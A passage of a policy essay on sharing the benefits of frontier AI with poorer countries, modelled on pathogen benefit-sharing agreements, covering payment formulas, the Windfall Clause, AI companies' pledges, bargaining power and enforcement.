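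Penalties work best if the supplier hands over the money in advance. A developer could deposit $50 million with a neutral bank, which would pay recipients $1 million for every day without the promised service. This would encourage the developer to prepare for outages, but it would hardly deter a government from cutting off the service if it believed that doing so would prevent attacks or save its own citizens' lives. The payment is better understood as compensation. A hospital might use it to buy access to another model, but it would have done little for countries waiting on COVAX, because rich governments had already bought the vaccine.

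A simpler protection would be to arrange a second supplier in a different country before an emergency. COVAX needed months to replace the Serum Institute's doses, but a hospital whose software can work with either of two hosted models might switch within a day. A second hosted service would add little dangerous capability if both suppliers applied the same safeguards. The hospital would pay for some duplicate testing, and its staff should practise the switch, as WHO practised shipping its antivirals.

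## Deciding how much is owed

How much a developer owes can depend more on whether the payment is based on sales or profit than on the percentage. Based on its figures for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would have owed about $256 million under the plant treaty's rate for restricted products, which applies to sales, but nothing under the Cali Fund's rate on profit.

### What each method measures

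The table covers the main methods in the biological agreements and in proposals for AI.

| Method | What someone has to measure | Who can manipulate it | When money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of a common system's cost | The system's budget and each company's share of the market | The body that runs the system can pad its budget; companies can understate their sales | Every year from the start |
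| A percentage of one product's sales | Revenue from that product | The company can bundle it with other products and assign the revenue to those | Once the product sells |
| A percentage of total revenue | All the company's sales | The company can change how it records sales through partners | As soon as the company sells anything |
| A percentage of profit | Revenue minus costs | The company can raise its costs or move profit to an affiliate abroad | Only in profitable years |
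| A share of output | Production, such as doses or computing time | The company can understate its capacity or hand over its least useful output | As goods, when the company produces them |
| A charge above a high profit level | Profit, and the size of the world economy if the level depends on it | The company can shift profit or split itself into smaller companies | Perhaps never |

Revenue is harder to manipulate than profit, but it still depends on accounting choices. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through Amazon's cloud platform, and Amazon keeps $20. The developer can record $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 in revenue. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic apparently uses the first method for some cloud sales, while OpenAI uses the second for some of its own. Two identical companies could therefore owe different amounts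 unless the agreement requires everyone to use the same method.

A charge on particular products also requires a rule about how much AI a product must contain before the charge applies. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud sells no AI, though the model may raise its profits. Governments have faced the same problem with genetic sequences. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision in Yerevan invited views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, two years after governments had agreed to ask companies to pay for that use.

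Setting the amount owed as a share of output avoids disputes over the company's accounts, but the unit of output has to be defined. Doses of one vaccine are much alike, while the value of an hour of computing time can vary widely. A developer that owed 10% of its capacity could offer it at night, or on an old model that few customers wanted. The contract would therefore have to specify the model, the hours and the longest acceptable wait.

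Sharing the cost of a common system gives both sides the most predictable figure, but contributions don't grow with the companies' success. WHO's yearly charge on influenza manufacturers, for example, stays at $28 million however much vaccine they sell.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with a focus on harm from the technology that earned it, such as lost jobs. The proposed rates rise with each slice of profit, as in an income tax. The slices are measured as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the obligation to donate.

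| Slice of the company's annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The paper gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

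The case for signing early is that the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company has a 1% chance of earning a windfall and would then owe the same sum every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, although the usual method of discounting gives about $1.1 billion from the same assumptions. Either sum is modest for a commitment with no end date. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year alone.

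American directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts usually defer to directors' judgement about donations, and assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause with share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion, though the company had been worth only about $100 million earlier that year. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew at the time how much the options would be worth.

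This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rose from 1% to 20%, the expected cost would be twenty times as high, and higher still if the windfall were also expected sooner. Dennis and colleagues also warn that the cost of passing the threshold could outweigh any gain to the company's public image, which would be a legal problem for a company that exists to maximise profit.

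A company's legal form can give its directors more freedom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing to sell shares to the public. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct affects. Its directors could probably sign a windfall clause more easily than those of an ordinary company, but this legal form doesn't oblige them to.

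Enforcement is the more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, or simply refuse, and they concede that the clause probably can't stop a company that intends to break its word. A company could also split itself up to owe less. If world output were $120 trillion, one company with $300 billion in profit would owe $1.8 billion, while three companies with $100 billion each would owe nothing. The contract would have to treat companies under common control as one, and give somebody the right to sue and the money to do it.

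Critics also ask why governments shouldn't just tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, and suggest that the clause could excuse a company if its donations and taxes together became too heavy. But they argue that companies can sign now, without waiting for a political majority, and that a donor can spend the money in any country. The second advantage matters a great deal for benefit sharing, because most taxes stay in the country that collects them.

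### One company under several formulas

*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC as reporting that Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The biological formulas were not designed for such a company, so applying them requires assumptions. The table counts all of Anthropic's revenue as sales of closed models, the nearest equivalent to restricted seeds. It also uses illustrative round numbers for Anthropic's share of the AI market (30%) and annual world output ($120 trillion).

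| Formula | Calculation | Owed for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Plant treaty, restricted-product rate | 0.77% × $33.24 billion | $255.9 million |
| Plant treaty, whole-crop rate | 0.5% × $33.24 billion | $166.2 million |
| Cali Fund, revenue rate | 0.1% × $33.24 billion | $33.2 million |
| Fixed sum like the influenza framework's | 30% × $28 million × 9/12 | $6.3 million |
| Cali Fund, profit rate | 1% of profit, but the company made a loss | Nothing |
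| Windfall Clause | Profit is below 0.1% of world output | Nothing |

Anthropic would be large enough for the Cali Fund despite its loss, because a company has to exceed only two of the three thresholds, and Anthropic easily exceeds those for assets and sales. But if companies may choose between the two rates, a loss-making company will choose the profit rate and pay nothing.

Most of that $104 billion comes from accounting adjustments rather than spending. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. In the first half of the year, these adjustments made up $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company is actually profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over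 the same six months.

Operating profit leaves out the notes, but a company's promises to charity can still eliminate what it owes under a charge on that profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. The third quarter's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

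Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit figure, which excludes those charges and share-based pay. By that measure, it made $1.6 billion in the first half of the year and about $2.6 billion in the third quarter. One percent of the total would be about $42 million, more than it would owe at the Cali Fund's revenue rate. A treaty that says only "1% of profit" could therefore produce a bill of $42 million or nothing, depending on which profit figure the drafters meant.

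OpenAI would also have owed nothing under a charge on profit, because it spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). At the Cali Fund's revenue rate, it would have owed $13 million.

A charge on revenue takes cash that companies losing money may need to survive, which is a reason to spare them. But developers can grow enormous while reporting losses, because they spend their income on computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. If a fund depends on profit, poorer countries may wait many years for its first payment while the technology is already changing their economies.

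The Windfall Clause would take even longer to require payments, because its threshold in this example is $120 billion of profit a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit. The clause would also bring in less than the Cali Fund's profit rate until a company's profits passed about $1.2 trillion, where the clause's 20% rate begins. A company with $500 billion in profit would owe $3.8 billion under the clause and $5 billion at the Cali Fund's rate. With $3 trillion in profit, it would owe $371 billion under the clause and $30 billion at the Cali Fund's rate.

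The two kinds of charge suit different periods. A small charge on revenue would bring in money now and give everyone practice in collecting it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted their 1% bracket to serve as that trial run, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both far below it. An agreement could include both charges and deduct a company's revenue payments from any later windfall payment.

### Giving shares instead of profits

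The rise in Anthropic's value that caused most of its reported loss also made its shareholders richer. A fund that owned shares would have gained while a charge on profit would have raised nothing. The largest commitments by AI companies and their founders are now made in shares.

OpenAI's original structure was closer to a Windfall Clause. Once investors had received a high rate of return, any further profits were to go to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues, writing in early 2025, cited reports that the company planned to drop this limit because it put investors off. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and replaced the limit with ordinary shares, though the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. OpenAI gave up the limit once it made raising money harder, and companies that sign a Windfall Clause might do the same.

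At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. That year is a poor guide to its later giving because its new structure dated only from October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the most recent eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is still only 0.6% of the assets it held at the end of 2025.

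Anthropic has set up a Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of the company's shares to it, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% of a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The contribution can therefore grow with the company's success, as under the Windfall Clause, but the board decides whether to increase it. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the fund's shares at about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will distribute any money.

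Anthropic's seven founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share. The company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders must wait up to a year before selling most of their shares, and they have not decided who will receive the money. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, adds that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Fulfilling the pledges would therefore spread the founders' wealth but very little of their power.

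The founders' pledge of $112 billion is more than 3,000 times what their company would have paid in nine months at the Cali Fund's revenue rate. But a health ministry can't plan around it, because no country has a claim to any of the money. Donors may also prefer to give close to home. In November, Anthropic separately pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of the first payments went to a food bank and a winter shelter.

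The founders could make their pledge more useful to poorer countries by irrevocably transferring the shares to an independent trust that must sell them gradually, on a schedule, and reserve a minimum portion for those countries. Gradual selling would matter because share values change quickly. Canelakes reports that the combined value of Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching shares fell from an estimated $156 billion to $144 billion within four days. The trust should have no role in judging whether the company's models are safe, since it would gain if the company sold them quickly.

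Public funds would depend less on the founders' goodwill. Dennis and colleagues suggest a global fund with commitments from developers, philanthropists and the states that lead in AI. They cite Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as examples. Governments can tax companies that refuse to donate, but voters may want the revenue spent at home. Public commitments so far have been small compared with the companies' pledges. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners promised about $100 million for AI and development in Africa.

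### Putting a value on access, training and data

A developer may prefer to provide its own products instead of money, and the parties then have to decide how much of its debt those products cover. A year of free model use can be valued in at least three ways, and the results can differ widely.

A rural clinic that asks a model a hundred questions a day would pay about $1,300 a year at Anthropic's list price. Giving the clinic this access for free would probably cost the provider less. If running the model costs 40% of the price, which is only a guess, the provider spends $520. The gift may be worth even less to the clinic. If a weaker model at $200 a year would have answered nearly all its questions, the gift saves the clinic $200 and gives it somewhat better answers. The provider could then report a $1,300 contribution that cost it $520 and was worth perhaps $250 to the clinic.

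The order of these values can also differ. Dennis and colleagues note that some developers operate at a loss and may be keeping prices low to win users. If so, a heavily used account could cost more to supply than its list price. A clinic might gain far more than $1,300 if one answer prevented a death.

List prices are especially misleading for individual subscriptions. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. A company that gave 10,000 people there a free year could claim to have donated $2.4 million, though hardly any of them would have paid that price.

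The fairest rule is to credit the company with its audited cost of supply and to measure the value to recipients separately. One way to measure that value would be to offer clinics a choice between a year's access and $500 in cash, which would cost the company about the same. If most clinics took the cash, the service would be worth less than $500 to them, and the company should pay cash instead.

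Biological agreements have mostly counted training and data without assigning them a value. For example, the Nagoya Protocol's tally of countries that received benefits other than money gives a mobile laboratory the same weight as a copy of an article. WHO's records of influenza contracts likewise list which research institutes volunteered training, but not what the training was worth.

Adding such reports together can inflate the total in several ways. Suppose the University of Siena's influenza workshop, which took staff from 12 countries, cost $60,000. If each country reported receiving a $60,000 workshop, the total would be $720,000. A promise can also be counted twice, once when a company signs it and again when the company delivers. Data is even easier to overcount, because a company that posts a dataset online can name every country as a beneficiary, including those where nobody downloads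 it. The company might also have published the data without any agreement.

An AI agreement could avoid most of this by counting each course or dataset once, at cost, after delivery. It is harder to exclude work that a company would have done anyway. Drafters could list the company's existing programmes when it signs and give no credit for continuing them.

The Cali Fund has a stricter rule. Under the Convention's draft decision, only monetary contributions earn a certificate, so a drug company can't offer online seminars instead of paying. But a company that trains twenty geneticists in Ghana also still owes the full amount, which may discourage it from offering the training. A compromise for AI would let developers provide up to half of what they owe as services and require the rest in cash.

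## Reaching an agreement when the two sides want different things

Payment formulas matter only after both sides have agreed to exchange something. WHO's members have been stuck on reaching that agreement since July 2025, when they began writing the missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), about 100 low- and middle-income countries want guaranteed vaccines, drugs and tests in return for rapidly sharing dangerous pathogens, while rich countries want to protect their drug industries' capacity to innovate and keep sequence data open to them.

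### What Article 12 offers each side

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement outlines a system for pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Countries would rapidly share samples and sequence data from pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20% of its products as they leave the factory. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

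The article requires access and benefits to proceed "on an equal footing", a phrase that both sides can quote. But a manufacturer owes nothing until it signs a contract with WHO, and the article leaves the incentives for signing to the annex.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. On 22 May, the World Health Assembly gave them another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Assembly also told them to develop the legally binding contracts themselves, which makes it harder to leave benefits to voluntary promises. The Assembly could hold a special session in late 2026 if negotiators finished early, but they thought this unlikely.

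They have since narrowed some differences. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), members converged at the September session on the steps that follow a discovery: the country assesses the risk, notifies WHO, makes the material available through designated bodies and attaches a permanent identifier to it. They had not agreed whether any of these steps would be legally required. When the next session opened on 2 November, the African countries were still asking the others to discuss the design they had proposed in July. The session ended on 13 November, and WHO reported that members had made progress and reaffirmed the May 2027 target.

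### The federated and hybrid designs

The Africa Group, which represents WHO's African members, and the European Union each presented a full design in July 2026. *The Federated Model* (2026) describes the Africa Group's design, and the slide deck *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) describes the EU's.

| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data stay | On a national, regional or international host that the supplying country chooses | In databases that WHO recognises, some of them open to anyone |
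| Who has to register | Every user | Users of databases that require it |
| When a manufacturer promises benefits | Before it gets access | Before access, later or never, depending on the supplying country's choice |
| Sharing outside the system | Sequence data may enter only recognised hosts | Countries remain free to share elsewhere |

Under the federated model, a scientist registers once with a catalogue run by WHO and sends an analysis to run on the computers that hold the data. Only the results come back. Physical samples still go to specialist laboratories under contract. This reverses the usual roles in hosted access, since African governments would keep their sequences much as AI developers keep their models' parameters.

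The Africa Group says that such queries take 5 to 30 minutes and that a European genomic network already runs them across 22 countries. That partly addresses the worry about speed. However, most African countries lack strong genomic surveillance, as South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) acknowledges, so many would need a regional host before the system could work. The group also claims that copying at scale would be impossible because raw data never leave the host. This protection can fail once a virus spreads to a country outside the agreement, where a laboratory can sequence it and post the result.

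The EU designed its proposal with that weakness in mind. A supplying country would choose among three routes, labelled green, orange and red. On the green route, the recipient of a sample signs a shipping agreement with no duty to share benefits. On the orange route, the recipient also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later. On the red route, it must sign that contract before receiving the sample. The EU wants governments to compare this proposal with today's fragmented arrangements rather than with an ideal system that manufacturers might refuse to join.

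In *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, an article for Third World Network, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) object that the green route breaks the link between access and benefits, and that the orange route sets no time limit and no penalty for a recipient that never signs. A deadline would fix the orange route's flaw, but countries with the same virus could still undercut one another by offering the green route. The federated model prevents this among its members by applying the same access rule at every host, though it can't bind countries that stay out.

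### Registration, contracts and timing

Registration looks like the easiest dispute to settle. According to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, Germany has often described GISAID, a database that requires users to register, as open access. Pathoplexus, a newer database, reportedly told negotiators that registration did not necessarily conflict with its values of openness. As with influenza sequences, other databases weaken a registration requirement, because GenBank, a large public one, lets people download sequences without registering.

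More than 80 countries submitted full draft contracts in December 2025 and want the annex to include standard contracts. Others want it to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that imposing full duties from the earliest stage of research could slow science, burden small companies and drive users out of the system. Under the influenza framework, WHO negotiated contracts individually and took years to collect them, which is a reason to use a standard text. That framework also requires much less of universities than of vaccine makers, so one standard contract for each type of user might meet much of the EU's concern.

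The dispute over timing covers countries' duties as well as companies'. Many developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other governments want a risk assessment first, because scientists may find such a virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody. Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without promising medical products in such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that governments could not accept a duty to share on those terms.

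South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) proposes that countries' duties begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. Countries would then not have to hand over viruses when companies with only 5% of world production had signed. But a high minimum would let a few large manufacturers keep the system from starting. Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026) would attach companies' duties to the registration and sale of products, so the moment of access would matter much less.

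### The American health deals

While these talks continued, the United States was making separate agreements with many of the same countries. In December 2025 it signed health deals with 14 African states, some alongside trade deals profitable to American companies, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Signs Bilateral Health Agreements with 14 African Countries*. By 19 November 2026 it had 36 such deals, most of them in Africa. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* reports that they cover at least $26.7 billion in spending for 2026–2030, an average of about $148 million a year per country.

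The initial US terms would have required a country to send samples and sequence data to an American-approved laboratory within five days of detecting a pathogen with epidemic potential. The duty would have lasted 25 years, and the United States would not have promised vaccines or drugs in return. The final terms vary, and Kenya's agreement reportedly left out the annex on samples. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements* (2026), an American campaign group's review of seven sample-sharing agreements, found minimal changes to the American template's weak benefit-sharing language and no improvement to a clause that lets the US government pass samples to companies of its choice.

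The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, concedes that the proposed terms do not forbid countries from also sharing with WHO. It objects because of the effect on bargaining power. A manufacturer that can get samples through the US government has less reason to sign a contract with WHO, and with each new deal, companies lose less if the remaining countries refuse to share. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reports that African governments told WHO's members they wanted pathogens to move "exclusively" through the common system, even as the United States pressed these governments to sign.

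Signing can still make sense for an individual health ministry, because HIV patients need medicine this month, while the common system doesn't exist yet and might deliver nothing until the next pandemic. But the Center for Global Development finds that almost all the deals represent major cuts from recent American funding. Public Citizen calculates that planned funding for 18 of the countries will be 59% lower by 2030, a reduction of about $2 billion.

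AI suppliers could divide their customers in the same way. A government that needs computing power now might promise its health records or exclusive use of American or Chinese systems in return, which would leave its neighbours with less to offer. These countries could agree on a few minimum terms before any of them negotiates, and publish the deals they sign. Secrecy makes undercutting easier. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements*, a tracker from an American health policy organisation, notes that only a limited number of the health deals have public texts.

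### What countries without frontier AI can offer

A country's bargaining power depends on how easily the other side can do without its contribution, and on whether the country can still withhold it after signing.

| What the country offers | How easily a developer or its government can replace it | What happens after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Easily if the data are public; with difficulty if they are closed health records or recordings of a rare language | The developer keeps its copy, and the country's power ends |
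| A market | Easily if it is small; with difficulty if it is as large as India's | The country can still withdraw permission to sell |
| Minerals | Slowly, because a new mine can take many years to open | The country can restrict exports, at a cost to its own income |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Easily before construction, expensively afterwards | The host gains power, but may lose the next investment |
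| A promise not to build or harbour dangerous systems | Nobody else can make it for that territory | It is worth something for as long as others believe it |

A federated approach could let data owners avoid giving everything away at once. A hospital could let a developer train a model on its X-rays using the hospital's own computers, then release only the trained model to the developer. The hospital would keep the images and could charge again for the next version. The developer would still get something of lasting value, because the trained model would retain some of what it had learned from the images.

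India's market gives it the most bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij call it the largest open market for technology giants and the second-largest for OpenAI, and suggest that India could demand access to frontier systems and the means to develop them locally. Small countries would have to negotiate as a group. If each of ten countries provided 0.5% of a developer's revenue, the developer could ignore any one of them, but losing 5% would be harder to ignore. The group would have to stay united when the developer offered its largest member a better price.

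Countries that export minerals have less power over AI than the importance of minerals to industry suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, and Chinese companies refine most of it. An export ban would hurt carmakers and refiners long before it affected AI developers. Congo might get better terms by bargaining with governments, which care about all these industries.

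A country with spare electricity can ask for a share of a data centre's computing capacity. Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt centre and the host reserves 3% of the capacity for local hospitals and universities. At 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that share would be about 2,000 chips. The operator could keep control of the chips and limit what was trained on them. The host should settle this before construction, so that both sides know the terms while the developer can still go elsewhere. A government that waits until the building is finished could demand more, but it would frighten off other investors.

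A country's promise of restraint is unusual because no other country's promise can replace it. If 40 countries forbid dangerous training runs and one welcomes them, a developer can move there. Each signature therefore matters, even from a country with no AI industry today, and will matter more as training a given model gets cheaper. This gives countries a reason to delay, since the last to sign can demand the most. A government might also start a risky project mainly so that others will pay it to stop. Equal payments to every country that signs by a fixed date would discourage both the delays and the risky projects.

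### Exchanging benefits for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" outlines such an exchange. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home and stop harmful capabilities from spreading. Members would share benefits with one another, partly to make up for the burden of regulation. A country that joined might receive computing power and hosted models it could not otherwise afford.

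The more the other side gives up, the more a leading state would have to offer. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by agreeing to restraint, so subsidised access to a hosted model or a good tool for finding software flaws may be enough. The tool could be narrow, or the model could be a generation behind the newest, so the exchange need not spread dangerous capabilities. A state in the chip supply chain might want military protection in return for cooperating on export controls.

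A rival with a large AI programme would need a far better offer than a country with little ability to build dangerous systems. If China stopped developing its most advanced systems in return for access to American ones, the United States could later withdraw the access and keep its lead. China would probably demand power that the United States couldn't take away, such as a vote on how the coalition develops new systems, or its own copy of the technology. But giving China a copy would spread the capability that the agreement was meant to contain. The countries most able to build dangerous systems may therefore refuse to hold back in return for any shared benefits, although modest benefits can persuade the least able.

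Treaty proposals define restraint more precisely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty with a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. A developer that exceeded it would have to pass audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

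The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the choice determines who would have to give something up. If an advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip reaches 10²¹ in about a month, while reaching 10²⁵ in a month takes 10,000 chips. A threshold of 10²¹ would cover university laboratories in Nairobi, which would have a fair claim to compensation, whereas most countries would give up nothing at present under a threshold of 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality outside their paper's scope, so a drafter who wanted poorer countries to join would have to add benefits for them.

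As in the pathogen talks, the two sides would disagree about who should act first. Recipients would want the benefits before they passed restrictive laws, and suppliers would want the laws first. The South Centre's idea of a minimum could help too. Countries' restrictions might begin once developers with, say, 80% of the world's hosted AI capacity had signed contracts to supply the benefits.

### Coercion, rivalry and later governments

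An offer is coercive when refusing it leaves a country worse off than if nobody had made it. By that test, new computing credits in return for a safety law are a fair offer, since a country that declines keeps what it had. Threatening to cut off a model that its hospitals already use is coercive. The American health deals come close to this, because they replaced aid that countries already depended on. JURIST's *HRW*, a legal news report on Human Rights Watch's analysis, says that a country's funding can change if it fails to meet the sample and data requirements and doesn't correct the failure. An AI agreement could reduce the pressure by leaving existing services out of the bargain, so that a country that broke its promise would lose only the extra benefits.

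A country that can turn to either the United States or China has a better chance of a good offer, but each supplier may drop its safety conditions to win the customer. Governments can already refuse American terms and use Chinese open-weight models instead. The Chinese government would see a coalition that excluded China as an attempt to preserve an American lead, and might form a coalition of its own. Both governments would have to accept at least a short list of things that neither would supply to anyone, such as models that give substantial help with biological weapons. They could still compete over everything else.

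The hardest objection to answer is that later governments can drop promises. Under the health deals as first proposed, African countries would supply samples for 25 years, but the spending plans run only to 2030. The South Centre notes that the United States did not consider itself legally bound by the terms and kept the right to suspend or end funding. Access to hosted AI is at least as easy to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) described access to powerful AI at the time as "becoming a governance decision".

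A treaty that the legislature has approved is harder to abandon than a memorandum, though a determined government can still leave it. A better protection is to make both sides' promises last equally long and divide them into small steps. A country might accept limits on training for two years in return for two years of prepaid access, and then decide whether to renew. If the supplier stopped providing access, the country would lose little and could repeal the law limiting training. This works less well the further one state pulls ahead. A government whose AI gave it overwhelming military or economic power could break its word without fearing the consequences, and other states may refuse to make large concessions if they expect this.

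### What governments have put on the table

Existing programmes offer sales, forums and statements of principle, rather than the exchange of benefits for restraint that these proposals describe. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 created a programme to help groups of American companies export complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Packages that officials select can receive federal loans and other finance. This could make AI cheaper for some countries, but they would still have to pay for it, and the programme's stated purpose is to extend American technological leadership.

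China has offered international institutions as well as its companies' technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists a July 2025 global action plan and a proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither by itself entitles a country to a specific amount of computing power. The open-weight models released by Chinese developers have probably mattered more in practice, and anyone can download them without promising restraint.

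The India summit of February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, whose charter on spreading AI more widely is voluntary. The United Nations has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in addition to its scientific panel. The panel can give small countries evidence that they could not afford to gather alone, and the dialogue gives them a place to speak, but neither can order a developer to supply anything. The UN's work on funding AI training and infrastructure has also concentrated on voluntary finance.

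Small countries could use the dialogue to prepare a common offer before they bargain separately. Ten of them might propose to require permission for any training run above 10²⁵ operations on their territory. In return, they could ask several developers for three years of prepaid hosted access and engineers to help hospitals use it. Few of the ten would give up a project they could afford, and the developers would supply a service they already sell.

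## Checking that suppliers deliver and recipients keep their promises

Suppose ten small countries obtained three years of hosted access in return for licensing every large training run on their territory. The developers might supply an outdated model or never send the engineers they had promised. One of the governments might let a company train a dangerous system without a license. An agreement therefore requires that suppliers deliver the promised benefit and that recipients not turn it into a dangerous capability.

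The biological agreements provide evidence mainly about whether suppliers deliver, because their negotiators seldom tried to hold back a dangerous capability. The best evidence about whether recipients keep their promises comes from civilian nuclear assistance, the closest attempt so far to share a technology's benefits while preventing its use in weapons.

### Enforcing at access, use or sale

A Belgian company might make a vaccine against a virus first found in Uganda and have a duty to share doses. To enforce that duty, a laboratory could refuse to send the company a sample of the virus, an auditor could check the company's research records for use of the virus's genetic sequence, or a regulator could keep the vaccine off the market.

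According to Knowledge Ecology International's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials*, negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex are working from a model in which WHO's only leverage over companies is access to samples and data, and governments play no part.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a September briefing from the same campaign group, Love (2026) argues that governments should enforce the duty when companies sell their products. Companies can often get a pathogen without WHO's help, as they could with the COVID-19 virus once it had spread worldwide. Conditions on access also make it harder for scientists to combine sequences with clinical records, animal studies and wastewater data.

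Love's other reason is that AI makes the use of viral sequences much harder to trace. Training a model on millions of sequences blends them into shared parameters instead of storing them as separate records, and later fine-tuning and laboratory feedback change those parameters again. Nobody can prove that a sequence led to a particular vaccine candidate unless the model has memorised that sequence.

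Love's draft text would have each government require manufacturers to show a binding contract with WHO before they could register or sell products against the pandemic pathogen, whether or not they had used WHO's samples. This gives firmer leverage than withholding samples, because a company that can get the virus elsewhere still needs access to markets such as Japan.

Love concedes that governments could ignore the rule and that it works only if enough countries adopt it. Some countries have opposed it because they don't want to enforce the duty or don't trust others to do so. The draft also covers only products for the pathogen in question, so a company could put off signing until the middle of a pandemic. Health ministers would then have to turn away a vaccine because its maker lacked a contract, which few would do. Governments could avoid this by writing the duty to supply WHO into law,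 so that it applied to every sale even if the company hadn't signed a contract.

The South Centre objects to requiring countries to share pathogens while letting companies choose whether to take part. A sales rule would resolve this objection wherever governments adopted it. But if countries gave up control of their samples before governments in the large markets had adopted the rule, they would have no leverage. Countries should keep the access contracts until then, which Love's proposal allows.

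### What permanent labels can add

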